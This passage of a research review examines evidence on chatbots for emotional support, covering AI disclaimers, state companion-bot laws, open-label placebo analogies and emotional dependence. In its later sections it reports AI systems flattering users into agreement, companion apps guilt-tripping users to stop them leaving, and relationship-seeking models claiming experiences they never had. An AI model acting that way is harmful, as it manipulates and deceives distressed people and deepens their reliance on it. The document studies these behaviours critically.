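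These are shares of conversations, so they don't show how many people talk to Claude this way. A more recent Anthropic analysis found that about 6% of a million conversations sought personal advice, according to the University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice. Is that prudent?* But that count includes conversations about job offers and personal finance, so it isn't clear that emotional use has grown.

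Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) reports that the researchers first tried to sort psychotherapy and counselling into separate categories, then merged them because they overlapped so much. A regulator applying the rules against simulated therapy would probably have the same difficulty deciding which of these conversations were therapy.

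Anthropic also looked at whether people sounded happier by the end of a conversation. In conversations with at least six messages from the user, a Claude model rated the tone of the first three and the last three, from −1 (very negative) to +1 (very positive). Excluding roleplay, the average rating rose slightly in every kind of affective conversation. The most common result was no change, and large swings in either direction were rare.

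This is weak evidence that talking to Claude makes people feel better, because the study has no comparison group. Anthropic also points out that people may describe a problem in upset terms at first and then discuss it more neutrally. The woman whose marriage has just ended might begin by writing that she can't stop crying and end with "ok, thank you, I'll try to sleep". Her tone would have improved, but she might feel as bad as before. People whom Claude annoyed may also have left before their sixth message, which would exclude them from the analysis.

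Anthropic says it measured language in single conversations and can't claim lasting emotional benefits, but it finds the absence of clear negative spirals reassuring. That seems fair for typical conversations, although the study deliberately excluded extreme patterns of use and delusions, where a spiral would matter most.

### What Reddit users value

Aghakhani and Rezapour (2026), in *Like a Therapist, But Not*, used Bordin's three components to study what people say about AI support when no researcher has asked them. They collected 5,126 posts from 47 Reddit mental health communities, published between November 2022 and August 2025. Language models labelled each post for whether the writer felt a strong or weak bond with the AI, whether it was helping with something therapeutic such as coping or reflection (the task), whether it served the writer's mental health goals, and whether the writer's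 overall view of it was positive or negative.

The researchers measured how strongly each component was associated with a positive view using Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). For two yes-or-no questions, it equals the size of the ordinary correlation. They left out neutral posts and posts that didn't mention the component being measured.

| Component | Association with a positive view (Cramér's V) | Posts |
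|---|---|---|
| Task | 0.93 | 2,414 |
| Goal | 0.79 | 1,954 |
| Bond | 0.12 | 855 |

At face value, people like AI support when it helps them do something, and a bond matters very little. Its correlation of 0.12 with their views explains only about 1% of the variation. Posts about companionship more often described an AI that failed on all three components of the alliance. When writers described a strong bond but a negative experience, they often worried that they had become too attached. Reassurance-seeking, which can keep OCD going, also drew more negative views than most uses.

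However, the figures for tasks and goals are suspiciously high. Psychologists almost never find a correlation of 0.93 between two different things. The task label records whether the AI is helping, and the overall-view label records whether the writer liked the experience, so a post saying "ChatGPT helped me calm down" almost determines both labels. Much of the association may come from measuring the same thing twice. The low figure for the bond is more informative, because the same overlap should have raised it too. People can evidently feel close to a chatbot and still think it is bad for them.

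Woebot's users rated their bond higher than their agreement on tasks and goals, but the Reddit study suggests that this agreement matters more than the bond to whether people are glad they used a chatbot. Aghakhani and Rezapour stress that they didn't evaluate mental health outcomes, so their study can't show whether users got better. People who post about AI on Reddit also aren't typical of those who use it.

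### Warmth without technique

The argument depends on evidence that users improve because of a chatbot's warmth when warmth is all it offers, and none of these studies provides it. Therabot and ChatMind delivered treatments, ChatGPT was free to give advice, and Amanda gave suggestions at the end. ELIZA came closest to listening without technique, but the trials compared it with MYLO rather than with no intervention. Randomised trials of everyday conversation with ChatGPT have focused mainly on loneliness and dependence rather than symptoms.

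Warmth alone may still help, since supportive listening by human therapists relieves depression and a chatbot might provide part of that benefit.

A trial with three groups could settle much of this. One group would use a chatbot that listens, reflects and accepts but offers no advice, explanations or exercises, another would use the same model with techniques added, and the third would stay on a waiting list. Shao and colleagues' review includes a Japanese trial with a similar design, in which some students used a chatbot that followed a treatment protocol and others only chatted. But the review's pooled analysis uses only the comparison between the protocol and the waiting list.

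Such a trial could be small and still test whether listening helps. If a warm chatbot worked as well as human supportive therapy, with an advantage of 0.53 over control conditions, a trial with about 57 people per group would have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit. Testing whether techniques add anything would take about 360 people per group, if the gap were 0.21, like the one between supportive therapy and other therapies for depression. That is more than most clinics could recruit, but a company with millions of users could do it easily.

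## Whether disclaimers change the effect

The people who improved with Therabot or ChatGPT in these trials knew they were talking to software, so knowing it can't have removed all of the benefit, though it may have removed some. Users may also hear a different disclaimer, that the chatbot isn't a therapist. Step 3 of the argument assumes that neither disclaimer matters much.

In Wampold's model, the disclaimers "I am an AI" and "I am not a therapist" should have different effects. "I am an AI" should weaken the real relationship, because the user learns that no caring person is listening. "I am not a therapist" describes only a role, and a human helpline volunteer could truthfully say it too. It should mainly weaken expectations, because the user has less reason to think that the conversation will treat anything.

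### What the companion-chatbot laws require

Twelve states have passed laws on companion chatbots, and all of them require companies to disclose clearly and conspicuously that the user is communicating with an AI, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws of New York, California and Hawaii are in force. Those of Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027.

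The states differ on how often they require the disclosure. Some require it only at the start, while others require repeated or permanent notices in long conversations, and several are stricter when the user is a minor. New York requires a notice at the start and at least every three hours after that. California also has a three-hour interval, but only for users the company knows are minors. Washington requires companies to prevent their chatbots from telling any user that they are human, while several other states have this rule only for minors.

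Most of these laws cover only chatbots that seem human and keep up a relationship over several conversations. Five of them (Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska) cover any chatbot that "simulates human conversation and interaction", with exceptions for business and other narrow uses. So the woman who writes to a general-purpose chatbot at two in the morning may be entitled to a notice in one state but not another. Even under New York's rule, which requires the notice to be repeated, she would probably see it only once before falling asleep.

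Legislators have shown less interest in requiring chatbots to say "I am not a therapist". Tobey and colleagues report that several of the twelve laws, and at least eight others, forbid companies from letting a chatbot present itself as a mental health professional. But a company can comply if its chatbot never mentions the subject. Colorado comes closer to requiring the disclaimer, as a condition of its exemption for wellness tools.

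### What an AI label does to a kind reply

Researchers usually test the effect of saying "I am an AI" by showing people the same words under different labels. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, asked participants to describe a difficult experience and gave them a reply written by either a person or Microsoft's Bing Chat. They independently varied who wrote the reply and who participants believed wrote it. The AI's replies made people feel more heard than the human ones, but people felt less heard when they believed a reply came from AI.

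The two effects seem to have been about equally large. Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, point out that people felt equally heard by the AI and by humans when the labels were accurate. That comparison covered only a single written message.

Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy*, ran nine studies with 6,282 participants. An AI wrote every reply, but the researchers told participants that it came from either a human or an AI. People rated the "human" replies as more empathic and supportive, and felt more positive emotions and fewer negative ones after reading them. In the first study, with about 800 people, the difference in empathy ratings was d = 0.34, according to *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*.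 At that size, a randomly chosen person who saw the human label would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person who saw the AI label about 59% of the time.

The penalty fell mainly on replies that emphasised shared feeling and care. This fits the worry about deceptive empathy, since people seem to discount most the statements that a chatbot is least able to mean. Participants also gave lower ratings to replies labelled as human when they suspected, without prompting, that the person had used AI.

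*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) found a similar penalty for medical advice. When people believed an AI had written the advice, they rated it less empathic (d = 0.27) and less reliable (d = 0.28), but just as easy to understand. Advice attributed to a human working with AI was rated no better than advice attributed to AI alone.

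The newest experiments have found a smaller penalty or none. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) asked people to rate advice that either people or GPT-4 had written for a friend facing a break-up. In their first experiment, with 641 participants, the label had no significant effect on any rating. AI advice with an AI label scored 3.91 out of 5 for quality, while human advice with a human label scored 3.64.

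In the second experiment, which had 500 participants, Festor and colleagues repeated the label on every page and added a picture of a robot or a person. This time the AI label lowered ratings of quality and of whether the writer seemed to share the friend's feelings. It didn't significantly lower ratings of whether the writer had recognised those feelings or wanted to help. The label may matter more when people can't overlook it, although the first experiment's results were in the same direction and the difference between the two could be due to chance. The participants were also judging advice meant for somebody else, and a person in distress might care more about who is answering.

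### Closeness under an AI label

Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) tested a longer exchange in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*. German university students spent about 15 minutes answering increasingly personal questions, such as what their most treasured memory was, and reading a partner's answer to each. The partner's answers came from either real students or fictional ones invented by Google's PaLM 2. Participants then rated their closeness to the partner by choosing one of nine pictures of two overlapping circles.

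Participants who thought they were talking to a human gave an average rating of 4.17, compared with 3.72 from those who thought they were talking to an AI. But closeness still grew by about 1.0 point during the conversation under the AI label, compared with 1.2 under the human label. People wrote about 8% less when they thought they were talking to an AI, though their answers were just as personal.

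In this experiment, the partner described a student's memories and friendships even when Kleinert and colleagues had told participants that it was an AI. A chatbot that is honest about itself has no such memories to share, so its users might feel less close to it. The researchers also excluded anyone who had mental health problems or was in psychotherapy.

| Experiment | What people rated | Advantage of the human label over the AI label (d) |
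|---|---|---|
| Rubin and colleagues, first study | Empathy of a reply | 0.34 |
| Reis and colleagues | Empathy of medical advice | 0.27 |
| Festor and colleagues, first experiment | Quality of relationship advice | Not significant |
| Festor and colleagues, second experiment | Quality of relationship advice | 0.26 |
| Kleinert and colleagues | Closeness to the partner | About 0.25 |

None of these experiments measured symptoms, but we can roughly estimate how much the label might affect them. In human therapy, a client's outcome correlates with the therapist's empathy at 0.28. If that correlation were entirely causal and held for chatbots, lowering perceived empathy by 0.34 standard deviations would worsen the outcome by about 0.1 standard deviations (0.34 × 0.28). Chatbots built for mental health reduce depression by around 0.4 standard deviations, and that figure already includes any loss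 from the label because their users know they are talking to a chatbot. The estimate leaves out other ways the label could affect symptoms, such as making people less hopeful.

Ovsyannikova and colleagues report an experiment in which people who disclosed their feelings in a 25-minute conversation felt better whether they believed their partner was an AI or a human. Putting a problem into words may help regardless of who is listening, just as the writing exercise helped as much as Amanda did.

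### Knowing it and feeling otherwise

An AI label can fail because the user doesn't take it in. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) cites research in which some people still thought a chatbot was human after it was explicitly identified as a chatbot. More often, users know they are talking to an AI and feel attached anyway. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* calls this "dual consciousness" and quotes a user of the companion chatbot Replika who knew "in the back of my head" that it was an app but said it still made them happy.

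People act on the difference between human and AI empathy when they have a choice. In the studies by Rubin and colleagues, they consistently preferred a human when they wanted emotional engagement, and Festor and colleagues report that people would wait significantly longer for a human. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* reports the same preference, but someone who has nobody to call at two in the morning doesn't have that choice.

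Repeated use may weaken the label further. In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025), people who kept using an AI for emotional and social purposes came to see it as more human-like. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) found that an AI tuned to seek a relationship made people feel more understood and more comfortable sharing personal information, although they enjoyed it less.

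The effect on people's lives is less clear. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned some people to chat with Replika and others to play word games. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises the results for 183 participants over 21 days. On average, Replika made no difference to loneliness or social health. But users who wanted social connection thought of Replika as more human, and those who saw it as more human reported larger effects on their dealings with people. So the people who most want company may be the most likely to disregard the label. None of these longer studies randomly assigned the label itself, so they can't show how much of its effect remains after a month.

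### "I am not a therapist"

There is much less evidence on disclaimers that a chatbot is not a therapist, because the labelling experiments varied whether the writer was human, not whether the writer was a therapist. Such a disclaimer is meant to correct what researchers call *therapeutic misconception*. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* uses the term for cases where users overestimate a chatbot's ability to provide psychotherapy because it sounds empathic and validating. Only two of the articles it reviews mention the misconception, so it is unclear how common it is.

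In the nearest experiment, reported in *The Transparency Trap* (2026), participants rated paragraphs of advice about high-stakes decisions, shown with different disclaimers. Across 378 ratings, trust averaged 3.94 out of 5, and people generally found the advice credible whichever disclaimer they saw. Yet they said the disclaimers had influenced them moderately (3.25 out of 5). If the same holds for emotional support, users may sincerely report that they noted the warning and then rely on the chatbot as before. But a warning could affect whether people trust advice without affecting whether they feel comforted, or the reverse.

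In their trial, Kuta and colleagues told participants to treat ChatGPT as a therapy chatbot, which is close to the opposite of a disclaimer. If this instruction raised people's hopes, it may account for some of ChatGPT's advantage over no treatment. A company that tells its users ChatGPT is not a therapist therefore can't assume they will benefit as much.

Labels also change how people judge therapy. PsyPost's *AI therapy is rated higher for empathy* describes a small study in which readers, mostly female graduate students, judged the same therapy conversation differently depending on whether they thought an AI had taken part. One of the researchers concluded that developers should treat transparency and expectations "as part of the intervention".

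### Placebos that people know are placebos

Research on placebos can help us think about expectations. A placebo is an inert treatment, such as a pill with no active drug. Doctors long assumed that placebos worked only if patients thought they were real. An *open-label placebo* tests this assumption because the patient knows it is inert.

In *Placebos without Deception* (Kaptchuk et al., 2010), people with irritable bowel syndrome took pills they knew were placebos. Their symptoms improved significantly more than those of patients who had the same contact with staff but no pills. The researchers told patients that placebo effects are powerful, that the body responds automatically, that a positive attitude isn't necessary, and that taking the pills faithfully is important. Most later trials have used a version of this explanation.

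*Effects of open-label placebos across populations and outcomes* (Fendel, Tiersch and colleagues, 2025) combined 60 randomised trials with 4,648 participants. Most control groups got no treatment.

| Comparisons | Number | Effect of open-label placebos (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63 | 0.35 (0.26 to 0.44) |
| People with a diagnosed condition | 24 | 0.47 (0.36 to 0.57) |
| People without one | 39 | 0.29 (0.17 to 0.42) |
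| Self-reported outcomes | 55 | 0.39 (0.30 to 0.49) |
| Objective outcomes | 17 | 0.09 (−0.12 to 0.29) |
| With encouragement to expect a benefit | 55 | 0.38 (0.30 to 0.47) |
| Without encouragement | 8 | 0.11 (−0.25 to 0.46) |

So people can know that a treatment lacks its supposed active ingredient and still report feeling better. By analogy, the woman whose marriage has just ended can know that nobody is sorry for her and still find a chatbot's sympathy soothing. The analogy is also a reason for some caution about the chatbot trials. Most of them relied on questionnaires, and open-label placebos have no clear effect on outcomes measured in other ways. Participants know which group they are in, so some may report an improvement out of politeness or hope.

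The analogy is weakest on expectations. In nearly all of these trials, researchers told people that the placebo would probably help, while a disclaimer gives people a reason to expect less. The eight comparisons without encouragement are closer to a disclaimer, and they showed little or no effect. However, they included only 423 people, and the difference between trials with and without encouragement wasn't statistically significant. Even in the trials without encouragement, nobody told participants to look for real treatment elsewhere.

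Kaptchuk and colleagues gave both groups a warm relationship with a human practitioner, so their trial can't show what happens when the warmth comes from a machine. But a chatbot, unlike a placebo, isn't inert. It can correctly explain panic attacks, and a disclaimer doesn't make that explanation less useful.

A company could imitate the placebo trials more closely by having its chatbot say, "I'm not a therapist, but many people find that talking like this helps." That would be honest if the evidence supported it, and it would protect the benefit better than a plain denial by keeping some of the user's hope. But it would also be riskier for the company, because a regulator in Illinois might read it as an offer to improve somebody's mental health.

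### The case against reminders

Public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in February 2026 that repeatedly reminding people that a chatbot isn't human could do harm. They say that people in relationships with chatbots already know this and become attached anyway. Laws such as New York's are based on the assumption that repeated reminders will make people less attached. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises the researchers' argument.

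That is good evidence that knowledge doesn't prevent attachment in everyone. It is weaker evidence that reminders are useless, because anyone put off by the knowledge wouldn't be in a relationship with a chatbot and so wouldn't appear in those studies. The second experiment by Festor and colleagues, which put the label on every page, also suggests that people can respond to being shown something they already know.

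Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also argue that reminders could strengthen attachment. People confide in chatbots partly because software won't judge them or gossip about them, and confiding brings people closer. WUWM, Milwaukee's public radio station, reports their concern that these conversations lack the legal protection of those with a doctor or lawyer. But the experiments don't show that an AI label makes people confide more. Students in the closeness experiment shared equally personal things under both labels, and in PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*, 22 adults disclosed more to a chatbot when they thought it was a person. Those participants had little to fear from a stranger online, though, while a teenager who worries that a secret will get round the school has a much stronger reason to prefer software.

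Their most serious concern is distress. Laestadius says that telling an isolated person that their one source of support isn't human "may backfire by making them feel even more alone". One participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of people who used AI companions, described a similar sadness about venting to an AI "because it feels like I have no one else". This participant didn't need to be reminded that they were talking to an AI. A reminder might have made the thought more painful, or it might have added nothing.

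Campos-Castillo raises the possibility that a reminder could encourage a suicidal user to try to leave this reality and join the chatbot in its own. A young person who died by suicide had expressed such a wish in a final message. One case can't show that reminders cause suicidal thoughts, but it is a reason to test them carefully before showing them to people in crisis.

Both researchers still see a use for reminders, according to Michigan State University (2026), and want studies of how best to phrase them and how they affect emotional dependence. They expect reminders to do less harm in less emotional conversations, and would pause them at some moments. A law that sets a fixed interval makes pausing difficult. If the three hours run out just after a user has written that nobody would miss them, the company has to interrupt with a reminder that the chatbot is not human. Legislators could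 instead let companies delay the reminder during a crisis, or require them to also suggest someone to call.

### What a disclaimer changes

Saying "I am an AI" reduces the effect of a kind reply without removing it. In most of the experiments, people's ratings of the reply fall by about a quarter to a third of a standard deviation, but these ratings don't measure how people are doing a month later. The effect of "I am not a therapist" on emotional support is unknown. It could be larger, because hope seems to contribute to the effects of both therapy and placebos, but a large effect is unlikely because people's trust stays steady despite disclaimers.

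The legal consequences are much more definite. In a state that regulates claims, a company that has its chatbot say "I am not a therapist" has done much of what the law requires. A user who understands the disclaimer also knows that nobody has taken on a therapist's duties and can look for someone who will, so the disclaimer is worth having even if it doesn't change how anyone feels.

A disclaimer mainly moves responsibility from the company to the user, who may be too distressed to take it on. Legislatures have some reason to require disclaimers if they want to stop people from mistaking a chatbot for a therapist, but they will need stronger measures to stop chatbots from comforting people or becoming their main source of comfort.

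## Whether warm conversation makes people dependent

A person whose main source of comfort is a chatbot isn't necessarily worse off. Human therapists expect some clients to depend on them heavily for a while, and many use that dependence in treatment. Since Freud, psychoanalysts have treated a patient's strong feelings about the analyst as something to work with in treatment. The psychiatrist John Bowlby, who founded attachment theory, wanted the therapist to be a secure base, someone reliable enough that the patient dares to explore painful things and can later manage alone.

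The way therapists organise their work limits this dependence. A session usually lasts about 50 minutes and the next is often a week away, so in between the client has to rely on other people and whatever they have learnt. If the therapist and client have agreed on a goal or a number of sessions, they can tell when they have finished. They usually discuss the ending in advance, including what the client will miss and who else the client can turn to. These limits sometimes fail and therapy drags on for years, and a therapist in private practice earns more from clients who stay. But the American Psychological Association's ethics code requires psychologists to end therapy when a client clearly no longer needs it or isn't likely to benefit.

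The woman who writes to a chatbot at two in the morning has none of these limits. The chatbot answers whenever she writes, she has no goal to reach, and nobody reviews her progress or plans an ending. So if users become dependent on warm chatbots, the cause could be the warmth, the missing limits or both.

Researchers rarely measure emotional dependence in the full sense, where relying on a chatbot displaces other support or interferes with daily life. They more often ask whether people feel sad when a conversation ends, want to come back, or would rather talk to an AI than a person, though people can have similar feelings about a good friend.

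### Heavy use and random assignment

In the best-known trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, each combining a way of talking with a type of topic. Participants used text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice. They discussed personal topics (such as what they were most grateful for), non-personal topics (such as how historical events shaped technology) or anything they liked. At the end, the researchers measured loneliness, time with other people, problematic use, and emotional dependence, which covered distress at being away from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it.

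Most participants were barely dependent. After the first week, they averaged 1.45 on a dependence scale from 1 to 5.

The mode people were randomly assigned clearly affected how long they talked. People with the engaging voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day, and people with text averaged 4.4. In the March 2025 version of the paper, the groups also differed slightly on the main outcomes. Voice users were a little less dependent than text users, and people given personal topics were slightly lonelier and less dependent than people who chose their own.

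These small differences are hard to trust because the researchers adjusted for time spent with the chatbot, which the assignment had changed. Comparing people who spent equal time partly undoes the randomisation. Someone who talks by text for six minutes a day may be keener on chatbots than someone who talks for six minutes to an engaging voice that encourages everyone to talk longer. The text user could then look more dependent even if the voice had no effect on dependence.

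People usually cite the finding that participants who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the trial lonelier and more dependent on it, used it in more problematic ways and saw less of other people. But participants chose how much to use it, from about 1 to 28 minutes a day. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but that doesn't account for later events. A breakup in the second week, for example, could lead someone both to talk to ChatGPT more and to finish the month lonelier. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. On average, loneliness and time with other people both fell slightly over the month, and the researchers acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

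### A model that seeks a relationship

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues came closer to testing warmth itself in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. A language model processes text as long lists of numbers. The researchers found a direction in those numbers that corresponds to seeking a relationship with the user, and added or subtracted a multiple of it while the model was writing. At a multiplier of +1, the most sociable setting, the model expressed emotions, disclosed things about itself and might claim experiences it had never had. At −1 it was cold and formal, and at 0 it behaved as usual.

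For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked to one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers also randomly assigned them to discuss either emotional and personal topics or UK politics. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

In the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 0–100 scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet people who talked to the relationship-seeking versions were sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points on average, and the sadness grew over the month. About 23% of all participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, which the researchers treat as an early sign of dependence. They estimate that one more person shows this pattern for every 23 who get a relationship-seeking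 version instead of a cold one.

Both the topic of conversation and the model's manner mattered. In this table, all outcomes except emotional health use scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Effect of a relationship-seeking model, compared with a relationship-avoiding one | Effect of emotional topics, compared with political ones |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Reliance on the AI | +2.7 | +8.6 |
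| Comfort with sharing personal information | +2.5 | +6.7 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | +7.5 |
| Emotional health, in standard deviations | 0.00 | −0.06 |

Reliance here means wanting to discuss problems with the AI between sessions and acting on what it said. Emotional topics increased reliance about three times as much as a relationship-seeking manner did. A company that made its chatbot less warm but still let people talk to it about their troubles might reduce reliance only slightly.

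Attachment peaked at a friendliness multiplier of about 0.5, and the most sociable version put some people off. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 behaved like a version with a multiplier of 0.28, which would put ordinary chatbots fairly close to the peak. A single conversation with a relationship-seeking version had no detectable effect a month later on whether people wanted AI companionship, but a month of conversations did.

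The relationship-seeking versions slightly improved people's mood straight after a conversation, but the effect faded over the month, and by the end these versions had made no difference to emotional or social health. People who discussed emotional topics finished in slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, but no worse than people who had talked to the AI only once. The researchers think emotional conversations may be a missed opportunity rather than a direct harm, though they hadn't randomly assigned people between the two trials.

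The trial tested several relationship-seeking behaviours together, but a chatbot can be warm without all of them. The trial therefore can't show how attached people would become to a chatbot that only listened kindly.

### Choosing the AI next time

People can also come to prefer AI without becoming attached to a particular chatbot. In two of the experiments in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), participants texted either an AI or another participant for five minutes about a recent emotional experience. Both kinds of listener had instructions to be supportive. Afterwards, 70% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI over a human stranger next time, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a person. Some people who had originally wanted a human preferred an AI after talking to one.

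The effect works in both directions, since talking to a person made people more likely to choose a person. Participants had expected a human listener to be more judgmental than an AI, but after five minutes with a stranger, they thought people were much less judgmental than they had before (d = 1.02). Someone who takes every worry to a chatbot may miss the chance to find this out.

Shi and colleagues also analysed the 28-day trial with OpenAI. Daily conversations shifted people's preferences from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations turned personal. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) calls this path dependence, meaning that past choices shape later ones. It argues that path dependence is stronger with AI than with people, because AI is always available and gives consistent support, while friends are less predictable. This is plausible, but the five-minute experiments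 can't show it, because they measured preferences immediately afterwards.

### Agreement and warmth

A chatbot that takes the user's side may be harder to give up than one that is only kind. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed people's actions 49% more often than other humans did. They also had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed their actions or didn't. People whose chatbot endorsed their actions rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to make amends, for example by apologising. They also trusted the chatbot more and were 13% more likely to say they would return to it.

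In another experiment, 804 people imagined being in a conflict and read a reply from an AI. Cheng and colleagues varied whether the reply agreed with the participant and, separately, whether its tone was warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like. Agreement again made people more certain that they were right, less willing to make amends and more inclined to use the AI again. The warm tone had no significant effect on any of these outcomes.

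This is the clearest evidence that what brings people back can be separated from warmth. However, participants read only one reply, about an imagined problem. The "dependence" in the paper's title means trusting the chatbot and intending to use it again, which is much weaker than being unable to do without it.

A longer trial suggests that flattery can affect people's other relationships. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 US adults to one of three chatbots or to no AI. One chatbot agreed with users, one stayed neutral and one challenged them, and all three had the same instructions about tone. Over three weeks and 12 conversations, users of the agreeable chatbot became nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with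 their social lives than users of the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), but their mood and the time they spent with other people were no different.

The comparison involves more than agreement, because Ibrahim and colleagues used a second step to remove validating language from the neutral chatbot's replies, and some of that language was probably what a kind listener would say. Feeling understood by the AI also statistically accounted for 59% of the shift in whom people would ask for advice. When 500 other people tried all three styles without labels, 55% most wanted to continue with the agreeable one, and they tended to say it understood them best.

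### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

Some companion apps keep people talking in ways that no therapist could defend. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, had GPT-4o play the user in conversations with six popular companion apps. The simulated user said goodbye after four exchanges, and the researchers checked 200 replies from each app for attempts to stop the user from leaving.

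In five of the apps, an average of 37% of replies were manipulative, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. Some made the user feel guilty or hinted at a secret, and others described physically holding the user back. The sixth app, Flourish, focuses on wellbeing and belongs to a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose. None of its 200 replies was manipulative, so a companion app can evidently offer support without pressuring people to stay.

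The researchers then tested such replies on 1,161 adults who had just spent 15 minutes with a chatbot. After an ordinary farewell, people stayed for another 16 seconds on average. If the chatbot said it wanted to tell them one more thing before they went, they stayed for 98 seconds. Curiosity explained much of the difference, and the more coercive messages also provoked anger. Enjoyment didn't explain the extra time for any of the messages.

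Staying another minute and a half is not emotional dependence. In a later experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that manipulative farewells also made people more inclined to stop using the app. But an isolated user who wants to feel needed might react differently from a paid participant who met the chatbot fifteen minutes earlier. A therapist who said "You're leaving already?" at the end of every session would weaken one of the limits on dependence.

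### The retirement of GPT-4o

A company can also end the relationship against the user's wishes. In August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5, it withdrew GPT-4o, a model many users thought unusually warm, from ChatGPT. It restored the model for paying users after protests, then removed it again in February 2026.

Eight months after the final removal, the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI) reported in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) that users were still campaigning for the model's return. One wrote that they were there every day, and that this was not stubbornness, delusion or illness. Another proposed that OpenAI release the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that GPT-4o could survive without OpenAI running it. This supporter valued understanding a person in real time far more than test scores.

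These users never want the relationship to end, while a therapist usually tries to make an ending bearable. OpenAI could announce an end date and offer a newer model, but it couldn't know which users were losing their closest confidant rather than a writing tool.

The reaction may partly be ordinary annoyance at losing a product people thought was better. *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reports that when OpenAI announced in November that it would retire the model, fans called the news painful and complained that its replacement, GPT-6.2, was inferior. Campaigners are a small and unusually devoted group, so we can't tell from their posts how most users felt. OpenAI estimates that only a small fraction of ChatGPT's users show signs of strong emotional reliance.

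Still, research on other chatbots suggests that some of this grief is real. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes a study in which Linnea Laestadius and colleagues looked at people who had become emotionally dependent on Replika. These people reported intense feelings of loss when the company abruptly changed or ended the relationship. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, a participant told her AI companion, "I don't know what changed between us". A person might say this to someone whose feelings seemed to have changed, but a chatbot may change because of a software update.

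A clinician would care less about the grief itself than about what follows it. Someone who misses GPT-4o for a week and then calls a friend has lost something they valued, but a person who stops sleeping or can't go to work needs help, whether or not they meet a definition of "dependence".

At the end of the month, participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial could choose to say goodbye to their AI, and 44% did. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with no more than 3.5% for any other version. Making a chatbot colder before it disappears may therefore be the wrong way to prepare people for its loss.

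### Loneliness and the case for relying on a chatbot

People who defend companion chatbots can argue that lonely people have more reason to use them, so heavy users would be lonelier than others even if every conversation helped. De Freitas and colleagues, who exposed the manipulative farewells, had earlier found that AI companions can relieve loneliness, mainly because users feel heard.

Relying on something helpful isn't harmful in itself. People with poor eyesight depend on glasses, and we don't think they should stop. A widower who talks to a chatbot every evening and still has lunch with his daughter on Sundays may just have more company than before. *Irresponsible Counselors* describes a group of companion users whom researchers call "satisfied dependents", who report less loneliness and more problematic use than others. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) cites a survey that linked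 attachment to an AI companion with both greater wellbeing and a less clear sense of self. Both findings are correlations, but they suggest that a person can benefit and become dependent at the same time.

The randomised evidence offers limited support to either side. In a two-week study of 296 new university students, a chatbot designed to be highly supportive relieved loneliness no better than writing one sentence a day in a journal, whereas texting a randomly chosen fellow student did relieve it (UBC, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, 2026). But companion chatbots may not be especially addictive either. In the 21-day trial that compared Replika with word games, the games were more habit-forming at a follow-up four weeks later, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*.

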